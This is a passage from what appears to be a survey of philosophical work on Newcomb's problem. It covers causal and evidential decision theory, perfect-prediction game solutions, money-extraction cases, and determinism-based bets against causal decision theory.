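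Ordinary English allows both readings, so it doesn't settle the matter. *Two-boxing is irrational* grants that Gibbard and Harper can stipulate what their "if" means, but this leaves open whether an agent should be guided by it. Dorst, in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, thinks that anyone attracted to their approach must either accept a theory much closer to EDT than it first appears or stop defining CDT by counterfactuals. The second choice needn't weaken CDT much. A causal theorist can list the things an act doesn't influence, such as the contents of the box, and hold them fixed without claiming that this is what "if" means in English.

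John Martin Fischer claimed that a two-boxer can accept the backtracking counterfactuals and still rely on dominance. Carlson (1998), in *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem*, replies that Fischer's argument is ingenious but fails. Fischer's position is awkward, because a two-boxer who agrees that she would get a million by one-boxing and only a thousand by two-boxing needs to explain why she takes both boxes. She could say that she can't reach a world with a different past, but then she no longer lets the backtracking counterfactual guide her choice.

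*Two-boxing is irrational* tries to get past the stalemate by asking what a two-boxer is aiming at. He can't be aiming at the most money, since he expects to get more if he one-boxes, so he can only be aiming at "more than I would get if I one-boxed". The paper holds that such an aim justifies an act only if, together with the agent's beliefs, it leads to an aim that we can state without "would".

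Its example is a businessman who wants to make more than his rival would have made in his place. He believes the rival would have made $1 million, so his aim is simply to make more than $1 million. This gives him a reason to turn down an easy deal worth $900,000 and work for an honest one worth $2 million. It gives him no reason to prefer a dishonest deal worth $3 million to the honest one, because both achieve his aim.

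Once the two-boxer has decided, he believes the opaque box is empty, so his plain aim is to get more than nothing. But he has believed all along that he will get more than nothing if he one-boxes, because one-boxers almost always find a million. The paper concludes that this aim can't justify taking both boxes.

The two-boxer does seem to have a plain aim that only two-boxing achieves, though, which is to get the $1,000 in the transparent box. The paper could answer that he wants as much money as possible, not those particular banknotes, and that he expects more money if he one-boxes. But that answer ranks the acts as EDT does, so the argument won't persuade someone who rejects EDT.

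### Fourny's two notions of free choice

The computer scientist Ghislain Fourny thinks that one-boxers and two-boxers both reason correctly, but from different assumptions about freedom. In *Contingent free choice*, Fourny (2019) represents a counterfactual by a function from the actual world to the closest world in which the agent does some other act. Whatever happens in that world is what would have happened if the agent had done that act. The two sides disagree about which world the function should pick.

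On what Fourny calls *independent* free choice, an agent chooses freely only if everything its choice can't influence would have been the same whatever it chose. Let Q be any statement about such matters, for example "the opaque box is empty". Then for every option A,

Q is true if and only if "if the agent did A, Q would be true" is true.

On *contingent* free choice, an agent chooses freely if it could have chosen otherwise, meaning that for each option there is a possible world, perhaps with a different past, in which the agent takes it. This notion doesn't determine whether the forecast would have been different, but it allows the further assumption that the predictor is right in every possible world. Under that assumption, "if the agent did A, the predictor would have forecast A" is true for every option A.

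| | Independent free choice | Contingent free choice with a predictor who is right in every world |
|---|---|---|
| Could the two-boxer have one-boxed? | Yes | Yes |
| What would the forecast have been? | Two-boxing | One-boxing |
| What must be the same in every world the agent considers? | The past | The accuracy of the forecast |

Neither notion involves causing the past to change. Fourny compares how the forecast depends on the choice with how entangled particles behave in quantum physics. When two physicists far apart measure such particles in the same way, their results match. Fourny says that if one had got the opposite result, the other would have too, although no signal passes between them. The example makes counterfactual dependence without causation easier to accept, but it doesn't show that forecasts depend on choices in this way, because a physicist doesn't choose the result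 of her measurement.

Fourny's definition of independent free choice is also stronger than a two-boxer needs. It requires that the choice be statistically uncorrelated with everything it can't influence, as well as counterfactually independent of it. No one could forecast such a choice better than by chance, so there would be no Newcomb's problem. Lewis, Gibbard and Harper accept that the choice and the forecast are correlated, and claim only that the forecast would have been the same if the agent had chosen differently. Fourny argues that if two things are uncorrelated, there will be a nearby world in which one changes and the other doesn't, but this doesn't show that correlated things must change together.

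In his version of the problem, the predictor has been right in all 1,000 games. That record is excellent evidence that the next forecast will be right. It can't show whether the predictor would have been right if one of those players had chosen differently, because each player chose only once. So we can't use the record to decide which kind of free choice the players had.

### Games between perfect predictors

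Fourny and his colleagues have worked out how people would play games if everyone had contingent free choice and predicted everyone else correctly in every possible world. The usual solution to a game is a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's choice is the best reply to the others' choices. To test for one, we change one player's choice and hold the others' fixed, as a two-boxer holds the forecast fixed.

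In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Peter and Mary are in separate rooms. Each can cooperate or defect. Peter's pay-off comes first in each cell:

| | Mary defects | Mary cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Peter defects | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Peter cooperates | 0, 3 | 2, 2 |

Whatever Mary does, Peter gets one more by defecting, and the same goes for Mary. The Nash equilibrium is for both to defect, although both would prefer the result if they both cooperated.

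Fourny (2017), in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, instead looks for an outcome that the players could foresee without wanting to avoid it:

1. Suppose that Peter will cooperate and Mary will defect. Peter foresees that he will get 0. He can guarantee himself at least 1 by defecting, so he defects, and the forecast is wrong. Nobody can correctly foresee this outcome, so we cross it out. We cross out the reverse case for the same reason.
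2. Only two outcomes are left. Defecting now leads to 1 and cooperating leads to 2. If the players foresaw that both would defect, each would cooperate instead, so we cross that out too.
3. This leaves mutual cooperation. Both players foresee it, and neither wants to defect, since defecting could lead only to 1.

Douglas Hofstadter reached the same solution with what he called superrationality. He argued that if a symmetrical game has a rational answer, both players will find it, so they need only compare the outcomes in which they act alike. Fourny's method extends the idea to asymmetrical games.

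Fourny proves that at most one outcome survives the eliminations, and that no other outcome is better for both players. But sometimes none survives. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head toward each other and each can swerve or drive on. Suppose each gets 3 if both swerve and 1 if they crash. If only one swerves, he gets 2 and the other gets 4. Swerving guarantees at least 2, so we cross out the crash. Driving on can then lead only to 4, so neither driver will settle for less. But at least one driver gets less than 4 in each of the three remaining outcomes, so we cross out all of them. Players like these can't always be both perfectly rational and perfectly predictable.

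*Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy, 2015) applies the same idea to games in which the players take turns. Peter is now a baker, and he decides whether to hand Mary a loaf of bread. If he does, she decides whether to pay.

| | Peter gets | Mary gets |
|---|---|---|
| Peter keeps the bread | 0 | 0 |
| Peter hands it over and Mary pays | 1 | 1 |
| Peter hands it over and Mary doesn't pay | −1 | 2 |

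The standard method is to work backwards from the last move. Once Mary has the bread, she gets 2 by not paying and 1 by paying, so she won't pay. Peter can foresee this, so he keeps the bread. Both get 0, though an honest exchange would have given each 1.

Fourny and colleagues start from the first move instead. Suppose the game will end with Mary taking the bread without paying. Peter would foresee this and keep the bread to avoid losing 1, so the game can't end that way. The only remaining outcome if he hands over the bread is that Mary pays. That gives him 1 instead of 0, so he hands it over, and she pays.

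| Game | Standard solution | With perfect prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Both defect (1, 1) | Both cooperate (2, 2) |
| Baker and customer | No exchange (0, 0) | Bread and payment (1, 1) |
| Chicken | One swerves and the other drives on | No solution |
| Taking turns to take or leave a growing pot | The first player takes it at once | Both leave it until the end |

In a version of the last game with five possible endings, the first player gets 5 with perfect prediction and 1 without it. Fourny and colleagues prove that the solution always exists and is unique in finite two-player turn-taking games like this one, where nothing depends on chance and no player is indifferent between two endings. They also prove that no other ending is better for both players.

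Mary's last move is hard to accept. She already has the bread, and she would get more by walking out without paying. Fourny says that she pays because, if she were going to walk out, Peter would have known and would never have given her the bread. Mary therefore has to believe that the bread she can see in her hands wouldn't have been there, which is harder than believing, as a one-boxer does, that a closed box would have had different contents.

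Fourny suggests that the players' beliefs are enough, whether or not they are true. People who sincerely think that others can see through them may be less likely to cheat. That may well describe some honest people, but it doesn't show that Mary's belief is correct. If Peter hands the bread over without predicting anything, she gives up 1 by paying. If he wrongly assumes that she reasons like a one-boxer, he loses his loaf. These solutions are therefore good advice only for players with good reason to think that everyone reasons this way.

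### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers ask two-boxers why they aren't rich if they are so rational. Lewis used this taunt as the title of his 1981 paper, "Why Ain'cha Rich?", and replied that the million had never been available to two-boxers like him. He argued that the predictor rewarded irrationality in advance, because it put out the million only for people it expected to leave the $1,000 behind.

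On this view, a typical one-boxer had a choice between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 and took the smaller amount. A typical two-boxer had a choice between nothing and $1,000 and took the larger. To compare them fairly, we should compare people who faced the same boxes. Suppose that 1,000 people one-box, 1,000 people two-box, and the predictor is right about 99% of each group:

| | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
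|---|---|---|
| Opaque box full | 990 people get $1,000,000 each | 10 people get $1,001,000 each |
| Opaque box empty | 10 people get nothing | 990 people get $1,000 each |
| Average | $990,000 | $11,000 |

In each of the first two rows, the two-boxers get $1,000 more. The one-boxers have a higher average only because so many more of them found a full box.

A one-boxer will object that this comparison matches 990 ordinary one-boxers with 10 two-boxers whom the predictor got wrong, and that an agent deciding what to do has no reason to expect to be one of those 10. More fundamentally, the comparison assumes that a player's opportunities are whatever she could have got with the contents of the box held fixed. If the prediction would have changed with the act, every player had the same two opportunities, a million for one-boxing and a thousand for two-boxing, and the two-boxers chose the smaller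 amount. So Lewis's reply shows that the taunt doesn't refute CDT, but it can't persuade someone who rejects the fixed-past reading.

In 2019 Ian Wells tried to use the taunt against EDT. He agreed that it fails against CDT in Newcomb's problem because the players have unequal opportunities. But he described another case in which, he argued, EDT's followers predictably end up poorer than CDT's despite having the same opportunities. Arif Ahmed replied that Wells hadn't described a decision problem in which this is true, and that EDT's followers do no worse once the problem is fully specified. Even if Wells is right about his case, it gives no independent reason to accept the causal view of what counts as an opportunity in Newcomb's problem.

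### Changing the act or changing how the agent decides

The counterfactual "if the agent had one-boxed" doesn't specify why it would have one-boxed. Its hand might have slipped, or it might have been the sort of agent that one-boxes. Sjölander argues that a causal model of Newcomb's problem should distinguish these cases. In his model, the act and the forecast don't influence each other, but the agent's decision theory can influence both. A predictor might pick up signs of that theory in the agent's eye movements, body language or brain activity.

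Sjölander also complains that philosophers say one theory does better than another without explaining how they are measuring this. He proposes to take the position of a policymaker who can teach everyone the same decision theory, and to ask which one would leave people with the most money on average. Let x be the money in the transparent box and z the money that may be in the opaque one. If everyone follows CDT, everyone gets x, plus z whenever the forecast is one-boxing. If everyone follows EDT and the predictor is accurate enough for EDT to recommend one-boxing, everyone gets only the z, again whenever the forecast is one-boxing. Write Δ for how much likelier a forecast of two-boxing is when people learn CDT than when they learn EDT. Then

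average under CDT − average under EDT = x − z × Δ,

so CDT does better if Δ is less than x/z. With the usual sums, Δ has to be less than a tenth of a percentage point.

How well the predictor has done so far doesn't tell us what Δ is. Suppose that half the players are old and half are young, that the old ones have always one-boxed and the young ones have always two-boxed, and that the predictor forecasts from age alone. Its record is perfect. But if a school now teaches all of them EDT, the young ones will take one box and find it empty:

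| | Average if everyone learns EDT | Average if everyone learns CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor looks only at age | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| Predictor detects the decision theory | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

If the two-boxer had acted differently but been otherwise the same, the opaque box would still have been empty. The prediction might have been different if the agent had followed another decision theory all along, depending on what the predictor looks at.

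The policymaker's reason for teaching EDT doesn't settle what an agent should do once it faces the boxes. A causal theorist can agree that the policymaker should teach EDT when the predictor detects decision theories, and still say that each agent taught EDT would get an extra $1,000 by taking both boxes. A one-boxer will answer that an agent's choice reveals which decision theory it follows, so the agent shouldn't imagine changing its choice while keeping its theory the same.

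### An offer that CDT accepts at a loss

A two-boxer in Newcomb's problem never loses money. But *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a case in which a follower of causal decision theory (CDT) makes a choice that loses money on average, when it could have walked away. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box she expected the buyer not to buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, and the buyer knows all of this.

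CDT holds the contents of the boxes fixed. Each box contains $3 unless the seller forecast that the buyer would buy it. The buyer can buy at most one box, so the seller can't have forecast both, and at least one contains $3. Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be the buyer's probabilities that the seller forecast Box 1, Box 2 or neither. Box 1 then contains $3 with probability p₀ + p₂, and Box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them must be 50% or more. The expected gain from buying that box is therefore at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so CDT recommends buying.

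| Forecast Box 1 | Forecast Box 2 | Forecast neither | CDT value of Box 1 | CDT value of Box 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% | +$0.50 | +$0.50 |
| 90% | 10% | 0% | −$0.70 | +$1.70 |
| 0% | 0% | 100% | +$2.00 | +$2.00 |

But whichever box the buyer chooses, there is a 75% chance that the seller predicted that choice and left the box empty. On average, the buyer gets 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 for its dollar, a loss of 25 cents. EDT takes this into account and recommends buying neither box. A buyer who follows CDT will agree with EDT's figures as soon as it has paid, and will wish it had bought the other box.

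Lewis's reply to the taunt doesn't work as well here. Even with the past held fixed, every buyer could have made $2 by choosing a box with money in it, so followers of CDT can't say that the seller reserved the profits for other people. They can say that people who decline would have had better odds of finding money if they had bought, since the seller usually expected them to decline and filled both boxes. But followers of CDT still lose money on average, and people who decline lose nothing.

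Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the seller needs only a slight advantage over chance, although defenders of CDT might object that nobody could predict a rational buyer well enough to make the offer. Suppose she is right 60% of the time and puts in $2.25 instead of $3. Under CDT, at least one box still has an expected net value of at least 0.5 × $2.25 − $1 = 12.5 cents, while the seller makes $1 − 0.4 × $2.25 = 10 cents on average. People are often that predictable even when they try not to be. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that had played about 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors and won 61% more often than it lost. A seller with the source code of a deterministic program could predict its choice perfectly.

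A buyer could toss a coin to choose the box. If the seller can't predict the result, the buyer finds money half the time and makes 50 cents on average. But standard CDT never recommends tossing the coin over buying the box that looks better, so some of its followers won't toss it. The seller can also watch for a coin and empty both boxes if she sees one. Tossing the coin then causes a loss, so CDT recommends against it, and the buyer is back in the original situation.

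Some causal theorists require that a choice still look best after the agent has made it, and they call such a choice ratifiable. None of the three options here is ratifiable. Once the buyer has settled on either box, the other one looks better. Once it has settled on buying neither, both boxes are probably full, so it should buy one. The requirement therefore rules out buying neither as well as the losing choices, which leaves the buyer no acceptable option unless it can randomize.

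A causal theorist can also accept the loss and say that the seller designed the offer to exploit people who reason well, just as Newcomb's predictor rewards people who reason badly. This reply is consistent, but it is harder to believe when the buyer knows the odds and is free to leave.

Oesterheld and Conitzer extend the case to make the loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The buyer can't bind itself on Monday to refuse the boxes on Tuesday. It knows that it will follow CDT then and lose 25 cents on average, so it pays the 20 cents. It could have kept its money by turning down both offers. Following EDT on Monday wouldn't help, because an agent that expects to follow CDT on Tuesday should pay on Monday under either theory. An agent using CDT on Monday predicts its Tuesday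 choice from the evidence, as it would under EDT, but when it uses CDT to choose on Tuesday, it sets that evidence aside.

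## What else would differ if the agent acted out of character

Suppose an agent's character determines that it will take both boxes. To work out what it would have got by taking only one box, we have to imagine it doing something its beliefs and desires would not lead it to do. Either its beliefs and desires would have been different, or it would have kept them and acted against them. The question of which to imagine also comes up in ordinary decisions without a predictor.

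### Changing the motive or only the act

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raises the problem in *Why would you do that?*. He supports CDT and thinks two-boxing is clearly right, but he worries about how to state the theory precisely. CDT values an option by what would happen if the agent chose it. If the agent has every reason to choose something else, what would happen depends partly on why it made such an odd choice.

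Suppose first that if the agent had acted out of character, its motives would have been different. A woman is afraid of heights, so she decides not to walk to the edge of a cliff. On this approach, if she had gone, she presumably wouldn't have been afraid. She may well prefer standing at the edge without fear to staying away with it, in which case CDT would recommend going. But if she followed that recommendation, she would still be afraid when she got there. The calculation wrongly assumes that walking to the edge would remove her fear. This approach also makes irrational choices impossible, because if people's motives always changed to suit their acts, every act would be the best one given the agent's motives.

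If her motives had instead been the same, she would have gone to the edge despite having every reason not to, perhaps because of a glitch in her brain. She would probably have turned around at once, puzzled and disturbed, and gone to see a doctor. She isn't asking about that scenario when she asks how good it would be to go to the edge.

Schwarz's second case is Professor Procrastinate, who never writes the reviews he could write. An editor has invited him to review a book. He knows that if he accepts he will never finish, so he sensibly declines. We can say, using invented figures, that a finished review is worth 10 to him, accepting and never finishing −20, and declining 0.

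| Why he would have accepted | What would have happened next | Value of accepting |
|---|---|---|
| His motives would have been different | With a stronger sense of duty, he writes the review | 10 |
| A glitch, with his motives unchanged | He notices his mistake and withdraws the next day | −1 |
| (What he should actually expect) | He keeps the book and never finishes | −20 |

According to the first row, the agent should accept, which is wrong. According to the second, the agent should decline, but this is right only by luck. If declining offended the editor and so was worth −5, the agent should accept according to the second row too. Schwarz also considers mixing the two approaches, with some chance of a change of motive and some of a glitch, and concludes that this only combines their problems.

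In Newcomb's problem, different motives might have changed the forecast, but a last-minute glitch would not have. Defenders of CDT who want to hold the forecast fixed therefore have a reason to attribute the different choice to a late glitch, though they must then accept the strange consequences of glitches.

### Holding some background facts fixed

A reader named Dmitri suggested a way out in the comments on Schwarz's post in August 2019, using a puzzle he had learned from the philosopher Ned Hall. Bob pays little attention to clothes, so it seems true that if Dmitri had worn a pink shirt today, Bob wouldn't have noticed. But Bob would have noticed if the shirt had suddenly turned pink while they were talking. We judge the first claim by imagining that Dmitri put on a pink shirt that morning, because we take it for granted that shirts don't change color.

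Dmitri proposed that deliberating agents also hold certain background facts fixed, such as that their beliefs and desires don't suddenly change when they choose. They also hold fixed that they choose for reasons, which needn't be their strongest but which continue to motivate them until the act is complete. On this view, the woman at the cliff would be scared, but she wouldn't turn back in confusion. For Professor Procrastinate, we hold fixed that he doesn't stick to his plans. Dmitri admitted that he had no published account of where these background facts come from. He also thought it could be unclear what counts as a single decision. If the review is due in half an hour, writing it may be one option, or the professor may only be able to choose to start, and have to decide again in ten minutes.

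Schwarz replied that some of the background facts we use to interpret everyday counterfactuals should play no part in a decision. The shirt example assumes that the morning would have been different if the afternoon had been, which is backtracking. He also asked what a woman with no reason to go to the cliff would say if we stipulate that she doesn't turn back and someone asks her why she is going. If she notices that she has made a bizarre mistake, it is odd that this doesn't trouble her. If she doesn't notice, she must have lost the ability to reflect on her choices, or be deluded about what she wants.

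Dmitri's proposal still handles most decisions, because people usually have some reason to take the options they reject. The woman at the cliff could walk to the edge for the view, and a two-boxer can see the attraction of one-boxing. Schwarz's objection applies to options the agent has no reason to take, which seldom come out best, though they can. Suppose the woman thinks she may have an undetected brain tumor. If she walked to the edge for no reason, she would be alarmed enough to see a doctor, who might find it. Under CDT, this would count in favor of walking to the edge. But if she went there because of that calculation, she would know why she had gone and would not be alarmed.

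### A different past or different laws

Determinism creates a similar problem that doesn't depend on motives. McNamara explains in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* that, on the standard theory of counterfactuals, a different choice in a deterministic world would require a violation of the laws of nature or a different distant past. In *Decision-making under determinism*, Schwarz traces the difficulty to CDT's requirement to hold fixed whatever the agent can't affect, including the past and the laws. As in the consequence argument, the past and the laws together determine the act, so nobody can hold both fixed and still vary the act.

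This rarely matters in practice, because hardly anyone cares exactly how the world was arranged millions of years ago. Arif Ahmed's *Causal Decision Theory is false* describes a bet that makes it matter. Suzie is certain that determinism is true, and she is free at least in the sense that decision theory should advise her. Billie offers her two bets on a proposition P, and she must take one. She raises her hand to take Bet 1 and lowers it to take Bet 2. P is the proposition that the past was such as to make her take Bet 2.

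| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | Gains $10 | Loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | Gains $1 | Loses $10 |

Ahmed makes P more exact. It is true if the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, guarantees that Suzie now lowers her hand. She can't affect what the world was like then, so CDT gives P the same probability, q, under both options:

U(Bet 1) = 10q − (1 − q) = 11q − 1

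U(Bet 2) = q − 10(1 − q) = 11q − 10.

Bet 1 is better by $9 in each column, so it is better whatever q is. But Suzie can't end up in the top left or bottom right cell. If she takes Bet 1, then the past didn't make her take Bet 2, so P is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, then P is true and she gains $1. She knows all this before she chooses. A bookmaker could repeat the offer and take $1 from a follower of CDT every time.

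CDT gives weight to the $10 prize because it considers situations in which P is true and Suzie takes Bet 1 anyway. On Lewis's account of counterfactuals, the distant past is the same in those situations and a small violation of the laws leads her to raise her hand. Ahmed shows that we can therefore relabel the columns for the situations CDT considers:

| | The laws hold | Something violates the laws |
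|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | Loses $1 | Gains $10 |
| Bet 2 | Gains $1 | Loses $10 |

Bet 1 now looks like a bet that something will violate the laws of nature, although Suzie is certain that nothing will.

A defender of CDT can point out that the bet has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, where many philosophers still take both boxes. Ahmed answers that everyone he asked, "in philosophy seminars and in pubs", preferred Bet 2, and that the causal theorists among them insisted CDT doesn't really recommend Bet 1. His poll was informal, but it suggests that the case troubles people who are comfortable with two-boxing. Ahmed adds that sensible people believe in determinism, but only a very strange person would believe that an infallible predictor had filled the boxes.

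Other defenders might say that Suzie's act causes the distant past to be as it was, since some philosophers define a cause as something a free agent could use to bring about an effect. Ahmed thinks a theory on which every act causes the events that caused it is no longer about causation. Defenders might instead deny that anyone can be free in a deterministic world, so that Suzie has no decision to make. Ahmed answers this with a version in which the laws are chancy. Let Q be a fact about the distant past that is 80% likely to be true if Suzie takes Bet 2 and 80% likely to be false if she takes Bet 1. Bet 1 gains $3 if Q is true and loses $1 otherwise, and Bet 2 gains $1 if Q is true and loses $3 otherwise. CDT recommends Bet 1, which loses 20 cents on average, while Bet 2 gains 20 cents on average. But this version is less of a threat to CDT, because it closely resembles Newcomb's problem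 with a fallible predictor, and causal theorists have already decided what to say about that.

### Elga's proof

Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proves that no way of supposing an act will give causal theorists everything they want. The proof covers any theory that values an option by supposing that the agent takes it and averaging the outcomes under that supposition. EDT and the usual versions of CDT are all theories of this kind, and they differ only in how they suppose an act.

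Elga uses two problems in which the agent either raises its hand or keeps it down. The agent thinks that some deterministic theory D, such as Newtonian mechanics, is more likely true than false. H is the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with D, entails that the agent now raises its hand.

- **Betting on the laws.** The agent raises its hand to endorse D or keeps it down to deny D, and cares only about being right. It seems obvious that it should endorse the theory it believes.
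- **Newcomb on the past.** The agent gets a large prize if H is true, and a small prize if it keeps its hand down. It can't affect what happened in 1900, so by the reasoning that supports two-boxing it should keep its hand down and take the small prize.

No single way of supposing acts gives both answers, whatever the agent's credences:

1. To endorse D in the first problem, the agent must find D more probable on supposing that it raises its hand than it finds not-D on supposing that it keeps its hand down.
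2. To take the small prize in the second problem, however small that prize is, it must find H at least as probable on supposing that it keeps its hand down as on supposing that it raises it.
3. If the agent raises its hand, D can be true only if H is. So on that supposition, H is at least as probable as D.
4. If the agent keeps its hand down, H can be true only if D is false. So on that supposition, not-D is at least as probable as H.

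Write P↑ for probabilities on the supposition that the hand goes up and P↓ for probabilities on the supposition that it stays down. Steps 2 to 4 give

P↓(not-D) ≥ P↓(H) ≥ P↑(H) ≥ P↑(D),

which contradicts step 1.

The conflict arises because an agent that holds the laws fixed lets the past vary with its act. Suppose the agent is 60% confident of D and holds this confidence fixed under both suppositions. Then H must be at least 60% likely if it raises its hand, and at most 40% likely if it keeps its hand down. Elga, himself a causal theorist, thinks there are viable ways to give up either of the two answers, or the idea of valuing options by supposing them, but he wishes he didn't have to choose.

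### Credences that change with the prizes

In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco (2023) argues that the agent needn't give anything up, because it may have different credences in the two problems by the time it acts. As Death in Damascus shows, CDT's recommendation can depend on what the agent expects to do, and the prizes influence that expectation. An agent facing the first problem may become confident that it will raise its hand, and therefore that H is true. In the second problem, it may become confident of the opposite.

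Fusco's main example concerns a resident of Hoboken, New Jersey, who can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. An excellent predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she forecast that he would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she forecast that he would go. He starts out 75% sure that he will stay and that she forecast this. Under CDT, staying is then worth 0.75 × $10 = $7.50 and going is worth 0.25 × $15 = $3.75. On Skyrms's model of deliberation, he becomes increasingly sure that he will stay. Fusco would also permit him to take the bus, because on arrival he would be confident that the $15 was there and that he had chosen well.

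In a second problem, another predictor has put $20 in his bank account if she forecast that he would stay, and $5 is waiting in Secaucus whatever she forecast. Going to Secaucus dominates, so he goes, and on the way he becomes confident that the $20 isn't in his account. He began both problems with the same credences, but he can reasonably stay in the first and go in the second. If he faced both offers at once, the combined prizes would create a third problem in which neither option dominates, so the case for two-boxing wouldn't apply.

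It isn't clear that this answers Elga, because his problems rule out a supposition that the New Jersey ones allow. The man in Hoboken can suppose that the predictor got him wrong, but nobody can coherently suppose that D is true, that D and the past entail a raised hand, and that the hand stays down. If the agent in the law bet is 90% sure of D and practically certain that it will raise its hand, it is at least about 90% sure of H. CDT holds H fixed, so H is just as likely on the supposition that the hand stays down. But on that supposition H can be true only if D is false, so not-D is at least about 90% likely too. Denying D therefore still looks at least as good as endorsing it. Fusco avoids saying whether the past or the laws would have been different, but this calculation uses only CDT's rule that the agent should hold H fixed, which Fusco accepts.

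### Letting the past or the laws depend on the act

A causal theorist could instead keep the laws fixed and let the past vary. Cian Dorr argued in 2016 that counterfactuals work this way in a deterministic world. Schwarz notes in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)* that CDT then gives the answers Ahmed wants. It recommends Bet 2, since P would have been true if Suzie had taken it. But it also recommends two-boxing in Newcomb on the past, where the agent would now raise its hand and give up the small prize. Elga suggests that a causal theorist might tolerate this, because only someone with very eccentric values would care so much about the state of the world in 1900.

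But a small change to the bet brings the problem back. Kment keeps the prizes and replaces P with the proposition that the *actual* state of the world yesterday, together with whatever the laws are, guarantees that the agent keeps its arm down. If the laws would have been the same whatever the agent did, the truth of this proposition doesn't depend on the act. CDT therefore recommends raising the arm, and the agent loses $1 as before.

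Brian Hedden's *Counterfactual Decision Theory* (2023) defends choosing by what would happen if one acted, even where the act wouldn't cause it. On his view, either the past or the laws depend counterfactually on a deterministic agent's choice, although the choice causes neither. Causation and counterfactual dependence also differ in more ordinary cases. Suppose that pressing a button will cause the world to improve tomorrow, but that if you don't press it, Mary will press another button with the same effect. Your press would cause the improvement, but Kment points out that you have no reason to press, because the world will improve anyway. Hedden's distinction explains how an agent can sensibly take account of something it doesn't cause, but it doesn't remove the conflict that Elga found. If a theory says that the past depends on the act, it won't recommend two-boxing in Elga's second problem,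 and if it says that the laws do, it won't recommend the sensible bet in his first.

Timothy Luke Williamson and Alexander Sandgren propose two more radical repairs in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*. The first adds impossible worlds to the theory of counterfactuals, so that an agent can suppose a different act while keeping both the laws and the past. The second describes the decision in terms that always refer to the actual world. Elga comments that both repairs give up fairly fundamental assumptions, so their appeal depends on whether someone can build a satisfactory alternative.

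### Leaving out outcomes that would break a law

James Joyce defends CDT by arguing that someone in Suzie's position isn't making a decision, because one of her options is impossible, though she doesn't know which. He doesn't mean that determinism rules out all decisions. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella can divide the possibilities into rain and no rain, and neither settles whether she will carry one. Suzie has to consider possibilities that do settle her act, because her winnings depend on them.

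Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, ask why a decision should stop being one because the agent cares about such a possibility. Suzie doesn't know which bet she will take, and one of them is plainly better. They propose that she keep CDT but give no weight to any outcome she knows would break a law. That removes the top left and bottom right cells of Ahmed's table, leaving a loss of $1 for Bet 1 and a gain of $1 for Bet 2. In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the agent doesn't know that any particular outcome would break a law, so their theory recommends two-boxing.

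They also describe a case in which the facts rule out only one option out of three:

| | Fact 1 (rules out A) | Fact 2 (rules out B) | Fact 3 (rules out C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | $100 (impossible) | $0 | $0 |
| Option B | $10 | $0 (impossible) | $10 |
| Option C | $10 | $10 | $0 (impossible) |

If the agent is 90% sure of the first fact, A is worth $90 under ordinary CDT, even though nobody who takes A gets anything. Joyce can't say that the agent has no decision to make, because the agent has two options whichever fact is true. When Sandgren and Williamson leave out the impossible outcomes, A is worth nothing and B and C are worth $10 each.

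Sandgren and Williamson's theory is less helpful to someone who isn't certain. Suppose Suzie is only 99% sure that P would rule out Bet 1 and that its falsity would rule out Bet 2. If she may ignore only outcomes that she is certain would break a law, she must consider all four cells again, and CDT recommends Bet 1. If 99% is enough to ignore an outcome, we need a reason why 98.99% isn't. They leave this open. Few determinists are certain of determinism, so the answer matters for almost everyone the theory is meant to help.

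### Combining EDT and CDT

Kment handles uncertainty with a weighted average. He thinks an agent should evaluate each option on the assumption that it is compatible with all the facts that its decision doesn't causally affect, including the past and the laws. If those facts settle the act, this gives the same values as EDT. If they leave the act open, it gives the same values as CDT. An agent that isn't sure should use

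value of A = w × (EDT value of A if the facts settle the act) + (1 − w) × (CDT value of A if they don't),

where w is its credence that the facts settle the act, given that they are compatible with A. Suzie is certain that they settle her act, so she follows EDT and takes Bet 2.

Kment's theory doesn't always recommend betting on the laws one believes in. He imagines an agent that must assert or deny a deterministic law L. It knows that exactly one of three possibilities is true:

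| Possibility | Credence | Is L true? | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Yes | The past and L guarantee that it denies L |
| 2 | 10% | Yes | The past and L guarantee that it asserts L |
| 3 | 30% | No | Left to chance, with a one-in-seven chance that it asserts L |

The agent is 70% sure of L. But asserting L is incompatible with the first possibility, and once the agent sets that aside, L is only 0.10 / 0.40 = 25% likely to be true. Denying L is incompatible with the second possibility, and once the agent sets that aside instead, L is 0.30 / 0.90 ≈ 33% likely to be false. So Kment's theory recommends denying L, which he finds plausible on reflection. But the recommendation is hard to accept, because with these figures an agent that asserts L has a 70% chance of being right and one that denies it has a 30% chance.

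The theory also makes the choice in Newcomb's problem depend on determinism. Kment accepts that an agent should one-box if it is certain that the unaffected facts settle its act, and two-box if it is certain that they don't. For agents in between, we can apply his formula to the standard sums and a 99% accurate predictor. Take an agent that is evenly torn between the boxes and 50% confident that the past and the laws settle its act, and suppose that neither its choice nor the predictor's accuracy bears on that question. Since the facts are compatible with one-boxing if they leave the act open or if they settle that it one-boxes, w is 0.25 / 0.75, or one-third. The same goes for two-boxing:

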